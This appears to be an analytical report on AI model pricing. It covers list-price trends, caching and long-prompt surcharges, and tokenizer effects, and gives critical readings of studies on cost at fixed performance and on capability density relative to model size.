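| OpenAI's strongest | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026) | $8 / $40 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | +60% | +33% |

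OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its flagship model at launch, but three months later the name Sol belonged to a cheaper model ranked below Astra. Prices have risen for users who always buy the best available model. For users who need only the performance GPT-5.6 Sol already had, the price of models named Sol is more relevant, and the price of a fixed level of performance is a better measure still.

It can also be unclear which model counts as "strongest". The table leaves out special high-compute versions, which can cost far more than the standard flagship. The most expensive model on Du's list in March 2026 was o1-pro, at $150 per million input tokens. If such models count, the figure of $8 for today's top price is too low.

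### Du's study of prices by tier

Du fitted price trends to 60 of 62 recorded prices from June 2020 to March 2026. The study also uses the prices of 318 models listed on 28 March 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and training costs from Epoch AI. Du sorted models by input price into economy (under $0.50 per million tokens), mid-tier ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (over $5), and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each group:

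P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt)

Here P₀ is the starting price, t is the time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time it takes the price to halve, is ln 2 ÷ λ, or about 0.69 ÷ λ.

| Tier | Prices | λ | Half-life | R² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Economy | 23 | 0.629 | 1.10 years | 0.192 |
| Mid-tier | 25 | 0.449 | 1.55 years | 0.307 |
| Flagship | 12 | 0.193 | 3.59 years | 0.031 |

Du concludes that the prices of cheaper models fell faster than the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, while flagship prices followed no such trend. The flagship fit gives a half-life of 3.59 years, but time accounts for only 3% of the variation in the twelve prices, so the fit can't distinguish a slow fall from none.

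Sorting models into tiers by price also hides flagships becoming cheap, because a leading model that costs less than $5 drops out of the flagship tier. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, but at $1.25 it counts as mid-tier.

Du doesn't apply the rule consistently either. Du lists GPT-4 as an example of a flagship in the definitions, but then uses its $30 price as the start of the mid-tier decline. The mid-tier curve begins at about $61 in June 2020, when GPT-3 cost $60, and stays above the tier's $5 limit until about the start of 2026. The 1.55-year half-life therefore partly reflects falling prices for OpenAI's flagships.

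Du also used a Chow test to look for the date when the trend changed. The test compares one trend line for the whole period with separate lines before and after a given date, and a larger F-statistic means the separate lines fit better. The F-statistic was largest for 1 May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005). That month, GPT-4o came out at $5 for input, half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek-V2 came out at $0.14.

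The evidence for this date is weaker than the p-value suggests. Du tried every possible date and kept the best one, which makes a large F more likely by chance. The 5% threshold for this kind of search with a straight line is about 5.9 in standard statistical tables, so Du's F of 5.74 just misses it. The break may also partly reflect the arrival of many small, cheap models rather than faster cuts to the prices of existing ones. The test doesn't establish that there was a price war in mid-2024, though one is still plausible.

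Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall in price, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. This compares the leading model of 2020 with a small model from a cheap product line. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at $75 in the same month as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and using that model instead would give a 25% rise. Across OpenAI's main flagships, the price fell 48-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-5, but only 7.5-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

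The 600-fold figure does show how much cheaper useful models have become. Du notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash beats even GPT-4 on most benchmarks, so customers paid far less for a much more capable model.

### Cached text and long prompts

Most of an AI agent's input is text the model has already processed, because each step sends the earlier conversation again. The discount on cached input can therefore matter more than the list price. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison's coding agents read 57.6 million tokens from the cache and 64,400 at the full input rate. They also wrote about 301,000 tokens of output and stored 769,000 in the cache.

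His bill was about $83, or $1.41 per million tokens, although the list prices were $10 and $50. Without caching, it would have been about $600. At Fable 5.2's rates, the same tokens would cost about $32, assuming Anthropic still charges 25% above the input rate to store text. That is 62% less, although list prices fell only 20%. Most of the saving comes from the cached rate, which TecAdmin lists at $0.20 per million tokens.

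Long prompts can push the bill the other way. Google was charging more for them by May 2024, when it doubled Gemini 1.5 Pro's input price above 128,000 tokens. Other companies later introduced similar surcharges:

| Model | Date | Threshold (tokens) | Input / output below | Input / output above |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 200,000 | $1.25 / $10 | $2.50 / $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 200,000 | $3 / $15 | $6 / $22.50 |
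| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 272,000 | $5 / $30 | $10 / $45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | November 2026 | 100,000 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.50 / $2.50 |

Anthropic dropped its surcharge on long prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 13 March 2026, as Willison recorded. The cost of a 300,000-token prompt to Sonnet fell from $1.80 in August 2025 to $0.90, although the headline price did not change. OpenAI and Google kept their surcharges. Anthropic later added one for Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, whose price rises fivefold for prompts above 100,000 tokens.

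Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same headline prices, but Anthropic charges one rate across Fable's whole million-token window, while OpenAI doubled the rate for long prompts on GPT-6 Astra. A 300,000-token prompt costs $2.40 on Fable 5.2 and would cost $4.80 on GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI has kept that doubling.

### When the same text becomes more tokens

A tokenizer is the part of the system that splits text into tokens. If a company changes its tokenizer, the cost of processing a document can rise while the price per token stays the same. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and again with Sonnet 5 in June. Willison counted the tokens in the same documents under the old and new systems:

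| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 42% |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 33% |
| The same, Mandarin | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1% |
| A Python program | 44,014 | 56,113 | 27% |

Opus 4.7's token counts were almost identical to Sonnet 5's, so by this measure English input to Opus became about 42% more expensive with no change in list price. Sonnet 5 launched at $2 for input, a third less than Sonnet 4.6. Because of the extra tokens, the English document was only 5% cheaper to send, while the Mandarin version was 33% cheaper.

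Prices per token from different companies are hard to compare for the same reason. In IT Brew's *In 2026, IT pros managed a blur of AI pricing*, JR Storment, who runs an industry group for AI billing standards, says he doesn't expect a standard token because every model treats tokens differently.

Many people don't pay per token. Willison estimated in June 2026 that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month, at list prices, from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on subscriptions that cost him $100 each.

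### OpenRouter's study of GPT-5.5

In *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, Summerville (2026) measured how costs changed when OpenAI doubled its list price. He used OpenRouter's billing records for people who switched their main model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, comparing 21 to 23 April 2026, just before the new model's launch, with 25 to 28 April. Both models split text into tokens in essentially the same way, and OpenRouter also applied its own token count to both.

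| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median answer length | GPT-5.4, cost per million tokens | GPT-5.5, cost per million tokens | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | $4.89 | $9.37 | 92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | $2.25 | $3.81 | 69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | $1.42 | $2.15 | 51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | $1.02 | $1.65 | 62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | $0.74 | $1.10 | 49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | $0.71 | $1.31 | 85% |

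Costs per token rose by 49% to 92%, less than the 100% rise in list prices. Summerville attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 writing shorter answers to long prompts, so customers buy fewer of the expensive output tokens.

Shorter answers can't be the main reason the increase was below 100%. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, answers got longer, which should have pushed the increase above 100%, but it was only 69%. For longer prompts, the answers are too short to affect the bill much. A 37,500-token prompt to GPT-5.4 costs about 9.4 cents without caching, while the median answer of 185 tokens costs about 0.3 cents. Making that answer 19% shorter saves less than 1% of the bill, or less than 5% if the whole prompt is cached.

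A change in caching could explain much more. If we ignore output, the average costs for prompts of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens imply that about 66% of the input came from the cache with GPT-5.4 and 74% with GPT-5.5. The true shares could differ because a few very long answers might raise the average cost without changing the median length. Users may also have sent different kinds of prompts in the two periods.

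The periods are short and not well matched, since the first ran from Tuesday to Thursday and the second included a weekend. People who switch to a new model within days may not be typical customers, and Summerville doesn't say how many people switched or compare them with those who stayed on GPT-5.4.

The study also measures cost per token rather than per finished task, so its figures don't include any saving from GPT-5.5 completing a job in fewer requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* contrasts these figures with Artificial Analysis's benchmark costs, which rose only 20%. Both results can be right because they measure different things.

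### What prices can show about serving costs

A company has to charge at least what its service costs to run to avoid losing money, so list prices give a rough upper limit on serving cost, though the true cost could be far lower. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, for example, costs $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output, but according to Willison, customers who let Meta use their data pay $0.10 and $0.20. The 21-fold difference in output price reflects the value of the data to Meta rather than the cost of running the model.

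OpenAI's price cut for Luna is also hard to explain by cost alone. OpenAI said it had lowered serving costs by 20%, partly by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the code that runs its models, but it cut Luna's price by 80%. If costs fell only 20% and the new price still covers them, serving Luna used to cost at most a quarter of the old price. Otherwise, OpenAI must have found other savings or is selling Luna at a loss. Competition was probably a factor, since Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

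Prices of rival models are weak evidence too. Du argues that OpenAI's high price for o1 reflected market power, citing DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which cost $0.55 per million input tokens when o1 cost $15. But R1 may have been cheaper to run, and DeepSeek may not have made a profit at that price.

Prices from competing hosts of an open-weight model should be more informative, since they all serve the same weights. Kimi K3 was available from seven providers in July 2026, and most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. But its licence requires larger hosting companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, so their prices may include a fee or follow Moonshot's own price.

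When computing capacity is scarce, a company may also charge more than its costs to limit demand, or ration access. Gizmodo's *How Much Does It (Really) Cost to Use Claude Fable* reported that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions in June 2026 and restore it once it had enough capacity. Anthropic postponed the removal, then made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive plans in July. Willison attributed the reversal largely to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol.

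Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026) reported an Axios analysis which found that the cost of renting Nvidia H100 chips rose over 2026, while two indices of token prices had fallen by November. Axios concluded that selling AI was becoming less profitable. That may be right, but chips are rented by the hour, so the cost of serving a token also depends on how many tokens a chip produces in that time. If rent rises by 20% and better software doubles the number of tokens a chip produces each hour, each token costs 40% less to serve.

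## The price of a fixed performance and the cost of a finished task

A list price applies to one model, which a better or cheaper one may replace within months. Researchers measure how much cheaper a given level of ability has become by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the lowest price at which any available model reaches it. The result depends heavily on whether they price a token or a whole task, because newer models often write far more tokens for the same task.

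### Finding the price of a fixed score

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the price, in dollars per million tokens, of reaching a fixed level of performance on six benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science), HumanEval (short programs), two sets of competition mathematics problems, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. To find the price of that score, one lists every model that did at least as well, with its release date and price. Going through the list by date, one keeps a model only if it was cheaper than all the earlier ones. Six models remain:

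| Release | Model | Score | Price | Price on fitted line |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Each price mixes input and output. GPT-4's $37.50 is the average for three input tokens at $30 and one output token at $60.

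A steady percentage fall makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the last step is to fit

ln(price) = a − b × t

where t is the time in years. The price then falls by a factor of e^b each year. Here b is about 3.7, which gives Epoch AI's figure of a 40-fold fall a year.

Actual prices did not fall steadily. GPT-4 Turbo cost more than three times what the line predicts, and Gemini 1.5 Flash cost less than a fifth. Nearly all the decline came in the first fourteen months, and the lowest price fell by one cent over the next seven. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a fall of about 27-fold a year. The required score was also low, since guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score about 25%.

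### Why the yearly fall ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold

Epoch AI found yearly falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. The spread is wide even within GPQA Diamond, as the rates implied by its fitted lines show:

| Score to reach | First model in the series | Period | Models | Fall per year |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 33% | GPT-4 | March 2023–December 2024 | 6 | 40-fold |
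| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023–December 2024 | 6 | 47-fold |
| 53% | GPT-4o | May–December 2024 | 4 | 900-fold |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024–February 2025 | 4 | 250-fold |

Raising the required score from 50% to 53% makes the price look as if it fell almost twenty times as fast, mostly because the series for 53% covers only seven months. On its fitted line, the price fell 53-fold in that time. The yearly rate of 900-fold assumes that it would have kept falling just as fast for another five months. At that rate, GPT-4o's $7.50 would have fallen to less than one cent by May 2025. The lowest price in the series was still 12 cents when Epoch AI's data ended in February 2025.

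The 900-fold rate also depends on one model, Microsoft's small Phi 4. Without it, the price falls about 30-fold a year across the other three models.

The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval fell the slowest, 9-fold a year. That series covers eighteen months and starts at only $3.25, so the price had less room to fall than it did from GPT-4's $37.50.

Some of the variation is probably real. Matching GPT-4 became about 16 times cheaper each year on MMLU and more than 70 times cheaper on Chatbot Arena, perhaps because small models can acquire some skills more easily than others. But Epoch AI acknowledges in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the price study is probably unusually vulnerable to companies tuning models to the tests and to test questions leaking into the training data. The fastest price falls also came in the last year of the data, and Epoch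 AI warned that they might not continue.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Suppose an older model solves a problem in 5,000 tokens at $60 per million, while a newer one writes 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, most of them reasoning:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens written | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per million | $60 | $10 |
| Cost of the task | $0.30 | $1.00 |

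The newer model costs more than three times as much as the older one to complete the task, even though each token costs one-sixth as much. It would have to finish within 30,000 tokens to match the older model's cost.

A newer model that costs more per attempt may still be the better buy if it succeeds more often. If the older model solves the problem on 25% of attempts and the newer one on 90%, each success costs an average of $1.20 with the older model and $1.11 with the newer one. This assumes the user can recognise a failure and simply try again. When a failure does damage or takes an hour to find, reliability is worth much more.

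The cost of a task also depends on its mix of token types. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents' work at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, output was 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the cost, while cached input was 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost. Those shares imply an average price of about $1 per million tokens. The three-to-one mix of input and output that fits Epoch AI's prices would give an average of $6. Using that $6 to estimate an agent's bill would overstate it about sixfold.

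### The cost of running a whole benchmark

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025, revised March 2026) deals with this problem by pricing a complete benchmark run. The researchers took the number of tokens each model used on a test from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the cheapest provider's price for that model, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. If a model's price changed, they counted the new price as a separate observation.

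They then fitted

ln(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)) + β₂ × t

where Y is the share of correct answers and t is time in years. The term with Y adjusts for performance, and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The logarithm of Y ÷ (1 − Y) stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%.

Their main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost. The results for GPQA Diamond, AIME-style competition mathematics and the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified are:

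| Benchmark | Observations | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 |
| AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to ten-fold fall each year. The evidence for SWE-bench is very weak. Its interval includes factors below 1, which would mean that costs rose. Agents on that test also reuse a lot of cached text, and the researchers had to apply current cache prices because they lacked historical ones.

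The falls in price shrink to 3.8-fold for GPQA Diamond, 7.0-fold for AIME and 1.6-fold for SWE-bench when every model is included. The higher rates therefore apply to buyers who switch whenever a better or cheaper model appears.

These rates are far below the top of Epoch AI's range, partly because they account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write. They also cover a later period and many more models. But both studies found that prices fell faster at higher levels of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, they found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

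### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Costs at a fixed score can fall because chips improve, because sellers accept smaller margins, or because models need less computation. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes by treating the fall as a product:

yearly fall = competition × hardware × algorithms

They assume that competing hosts of open-weight models cannot charge much more than their costs. The rate at which open-weight prices fall should then reflect technology alone, and any faster fall in the prices of other models should reflect shrinking margins. They divide the open-weight rate by the improvement in hardware and attribute the rest to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

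| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 3.3 |

For GPQA Diamond, dividing 5.3 by 4.6 gives a competition factor of 1.15, and dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for algorithms. The two benchmarks give similar factors for algorithms but not for competition. Shrinking margins should affect a model's price regardless of the benchmark, so the competition factors of 1.15 and 2.5 are probably not reliable.

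The hardware factor is the least problematic part of the estimate. Its value of 1.43 corresponds to a 30% yearly fall in the cost of computation. Epoch AI has since estimated that performance per average dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and rapid improvement afterwards. Using 1.49 instead of 1.43 lowers the algorithm factor only to about 3.1.

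However, counting a chip's arithmetic can miss other hardware improvements, such as faster memory, whose effects are then counted as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and software could both contribute to that gap.

The choice of which open-weight models to include creates a larger uncertainty. When all of them are included, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware improvement alone. The threefold gain from algorithms therefore describes the best open models rather than typical ones, and even for the best models the 90% interval on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8.

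### The rising cost of record scores

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark. That cost rose three- to eighteen-fold a year, even though tokens generally got cheaper, because the record holders were larger or wrote much more reasoning. The estimate rests on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests, so the evidence that costs rose is stronger than the evidence for how fast they rose.

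The researchers estimated how much of the progress was associated with higher spending by comparing score trends with and without adjusting for cost. On GPQA Diamond, the adjustment roughly halved the rate of improvement, from 1.30 to 0.68 a year on the stretched scale. On AIME and SWE-bench, it changed the rate much less. Adjusting for cost among only the seven models that set GPQA records did not change the trend, but the effects of cost and date are hard to separate with so few models.

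OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run the high-effort version of o3 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, and running some models on SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars. Across all the models in the data, including those that set no records, the average cost of a run stayed flat or rose.

### Whether frontier performance stays expensive

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the high cost of frontier performance will persist. As Epoch AI summarises his case, companies have improved recent models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The models improve mainly by learning to make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but the longer outputs add to the cost of each use.

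Ord also argues that reinforcement learning on its own yields small gains for the computation it uses. He compares two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. Using 100 times as much computation to answer questions raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the gain from training was roughly half as large, training would need two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times the computation, to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when answering.

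The cost also rises steeply as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. Two Hacker News commenters, thelastgallon and nopinsight, discuss a passage, apparently by Ord, that gives the cost for each hour a person would need to do the task. Grok 4 costs $0.40 an hour at its most efficient task length but $13 an hour close to its limit. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so one two-hour attempt costs $240. If the model fails half the time, each success costs $480 on average, even if checking the work is free.

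Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord's cost data cover only models that were among the best when they came out, so they omit how quickly later models reach the same level at lower cost. In its main example, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens at low effort.

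The newer model used less than an eighth of the tokens, but each token cost about three times as much, so the cost fell only about threefold. This is the opposite of the worked task, since the price per token rose while the cost of the result fell. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the low end of the five- to tenfold range that Epoch AI considers typical.

Epoch AI illustrates such a trend with a task that costs $50,000 when a model first completes it. After two years, the task would cost $500 if the cost fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if it fell fivefold. The range matches that of Gundlach and colleagues, but they used Epoch AI's token counts, so the agreement is not fully independent.

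Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axes of its charts, Ord read the slopes from a few points, and better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more effective. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a far smaller scale than o1.

Epoch AI accepts that very small models may never manage difficult work with many steps, and that distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, tend to be brittle. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may exaggerate how much cheaper real work has become.

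Part of the disagreement is about what counts as getting more expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task takes a model more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. If both costs grow at the same rate, the model is still as cheap relative to a person as it was before. But Ord's hourly figures already account for task length, so GPT-5's rise from $13 to $120 an hour means it is less cost-efficient on longer tasks.

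Redwood Research has also developed a measure that combines ability with cost. It multiplies the estimated share of tasks of a given length that a model completes by the estimated share of those successes that cost less than a set fraction of a person's pay. If a model completes 70% of two-hour tasks and 60% of those successes are cheap enough, it completes 42% affordably. The model's affordable horizon is the task length at which this figure is 50%, so in this example it is shorter than two hours.

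The evidence supports Epoch AI on the cost of existing abilities, since the cost of reaching older scores fell. But the cost of record scores rose, which supports Ord for anyone who always needs the newest abilities. Such users may never see a lower bill if they move on to harder tasks every year.

### Zhu's index of prices across the market

Fixed-performance studies look for the cheapest way to reach a score, but many customers do not buy the cheapest model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates how prices changed across all the models on sale. Zhu first gives each model a single capability score, θ, based on results from 64 benchmarks, and then fits

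ln(price) = α + β × θ + δ(month)

The term β × θ accounts for better models costing more, so δ measures how prices change over time at the same capability. If δ falls by 0.51 in a year, a model that would have cost $10 per million tokens at the start of the year costs about $6 at the end.

Zhu estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Tracking the price of each model, as statistical agencies often do for software, gives a fall of only 7%. This method misses the gain when companies launch a better model at a similar price, which they do often, while they rarely cut the price of an existing one.

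A 40% fall is much smaller than a five-fold fall, which is 80%. The studies use different periods and units, and they also measure different things. If one company offers GPT-5's performance for a tenth of the price and no other company changes its prices, the fixed-performance price falls tenfold while the market average hardly changes. Zhu's index also stopped falling in the last seven months of the period, when OpenAI was raising its flagship prices.

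Zhu then tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The table shows three versions of the estimate, all ending in July 2026. Two of them refit the equation over short, overlapping windows and link the monthly changes.

| Method | Starts | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
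| One fit for the whole period | April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Whether the estimated monthly change is a rise or a fall depends on the window, and every interval includes both. The starting dates also differ, because a monthly change can't be calculated until its window is full. The first version of the paper reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn that result.

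The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The results therefore don't reflect any changes in a model's token use over its lifetime.

Zhu's data can't settle the dispute between Ord and Epoch AI either. According to Zhu, Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given performance with the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting has fallen thirteen-fold a year since 2023. Only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate appear in Zhu's per-task data.

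### Which price series answers which question

| Question | Series to use | Unit | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will a known workload cost on this model? | List price | Token | The buyer must supply the token counts |
| How cheap has a token become at a given score? | Epoch AI's fixed-performance price | Token | Leaves out longer answers |
| How soon will today's best performance become affordable? | Gundlach and colleagues' cost at a fixed score | Benchmark run | Real work may get cheaper more slowly than tests |
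| What does it cost to keep using the strongest model? | Gundlach and colleagues' cost of record scores | Benchmark run | Only five to seven models per test |
| How have prices moved across the whole market? | Zhu's quality-adjusted index | Token | Treats all models alike, however much people use them |
| Has the typical finished task become cheaper? | None that is reliable yet | Task | Needs token counts for every month |

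A company whose model handles insurance claims well enough at $1 each can plan with the cost at a fixed score. If that cost keeps falling five- to ten-fold a year and the trend applies to the company's work, the same claims should cost 10 to 20 cents each a year later, provided the company will switch models. A laboratory that always runs the strongest model on problems no earlier model could solve should plan with the cost of record scores, which was rising when the data ended in November 2025.

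## Statistical comparisons of capability with size, date and other capabilities

Researchers can use scores from many models to estimate how much of the variation in ability is associated with size, how much is associated with release date, and whether models that do well at one skill tend to do well at others. The results differ by skill. Size is a good predictor of how many obscure facts a model knows, but a much poorer predictor of how well it answers science questions.

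### Capability per parameter

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao and colleagues proposed a measure of how much ability a model gets from each parameter. They use reference models of known size and estimate how large one would have to be to match the score of the model they are studying. They call this number the model's effective size. Dividing it by the real size gives the model's capability density:

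density = effective size ÷ actual size

Suppose the reference models score 46% with 4 billion parameters, 54% with 8 billion and 62% with 16 billion. If a new model with 4 billion parameters scores 62%, its effective size is 16 billion and its density is 4. If a later model scores 62% with 2 billion parameters, the highest density doubles to 8.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to open base models (models before any training to follow instructions) released since 2023, using five common benchmarks. They found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months and called the trend the Densing Law. They acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Benjamin and Lawrence say the fit used 29 models and call the paper "very suspect" without giving their reasons.

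Li puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months and illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. The example implies much slower progress than the law. A tenfold reduction in size over three years means a doubling every 11 months, whereas a doubling every 3.5 months would allow a reduction of more than 1,000-fold, to under 60 million parameters.

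The estimated rate depends heavily on the starting model. In Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 117 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in April 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters. Llama 2-70B had scored 114 nine months earlier, so the size needed for that score apparently fell 18-fold, which means density doubled about every two months. If the comparison starts instead with Mistral 7B, which scored 112 in September 2023, size fell less than twofold in seven months. Mistral 7B is the fairer starting point because the law describes the densest models.

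### Rare facts and science questions

Li tested whether the law also holds for the obscure facts he used to estimate undisclosed sizes. He added each model's release date to his fitted line:

A = α × log₁₀(N) + γ × t + β

As before, A is the score and N is the size; t is the release date in months, and β is a constant. The coefficient γ is the monthly change in score for models of the same size. If newer models store facts more efficiently, γ should be positive.

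A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points on Li's test, so a doubling adds nearly 5. If density doubled every 3.5 months, as the law states, models of a fixed size should gain that much in the same time. Li's exact prediction for γ, the monthly gain, is 1.29 points.

| Test | Models | Monthly change at fixed size | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare facts, Li's first version | 96 | −0.10 points | −0.31 to +0.08 |
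| Rare facts, Li's revised version | 100 | +0.13 points | −0.04 to +0.33 |
| GPQA Diamond, as Li reports it | – | about +2 points | – |

The law predicts a gain of 46 points on rare facts over three years, while Li's revised estimate is about 5 points. Both of his intervals include zero and exclude the law's prediction by a wide margin.

The result also held when checked by Benjamin and Lawrence, who found serious faults elsewhere in the paper. They refitted the line to the first version's data with adjustments for each company and each model family. They also removed the reasoning variants, dropped the open models Li had used to sort his questions, and tried both scoring rules. The monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero.

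Models may still have made some progress at storing facts. At the top of Li's revised interval, 0.33 points a month, the size needed for a given score would halve about every 14 months. More frequent refusals by newer models could also hide a small improvement in what they know.

Li explains the difference by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that handle language and those that carry out procedures such as reasoning. Better training can fit procedures into fewer parameters, but not facts. By this account, more efficient procedures should free parameters for facts, so factual scores at a fixed size should rise a little. The revised interval is consistent with a small rise, but procedures may also never have taken up many parameters.

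Li says his result falsifies the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence argue that it only limits the law's scope, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of rare facts. Benjamin and Lawrence also point out that scores on MMLU and on HumanEval, a programming test, rose over the same years for models of a fixed size, often by a large amount. The GPQA figure supports their interpretation.

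Li also reports that size predicts scores less well on other tests, with an R² of 0.71 for MMLU and 0.52 for GPQA, compared with 0.91 for his test of rare facts. MMLU's middle position makes sense because it tests both remembered knowledge and reasoning. The R² values are only partly comparable across tests, because very small models can only guess on GPQA, so their scores cluster near 25% whatever their size.

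### Size and date in Meta's Llama models

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it can show whether general capability behaves more like rare facts or more like GPQA. Meta's Llama models suit this comparison because one company made them all and their names give their sizes. Epoch AI's table has 15 dense Llama models with between 7 and 405 billion parameters, released from February 2023 to December 2024. The best-fitting line through their scores is

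ECI = 89.8 + 9.5 × log₁₀(N) + 11.8 × t

where N is in billions of parameters and t is in years since February 2023. A tenfold increase in size goes with 9.5 more points, and a year's later release with 11.8. Size alone accounts for 54% of the variation, close to Li's figure for GPQA. Size and date together account for 95%.

A year of progress therefore raised scores about as much as a 17-fold increase in size, so the size needed for a given score halved about every three months. This is close to the Densing Law's rate, although the uncertainty range is roughly two to six months. The two results aren't fully independent, because the ECI draws on some of the same kinds of benchmark.

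Progress was also uneven. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's smallest model gained 18 points and its 70-billion-parameter model gained 9. Llama 3.1-8B then scored slightly lower than Llama 3-8B.

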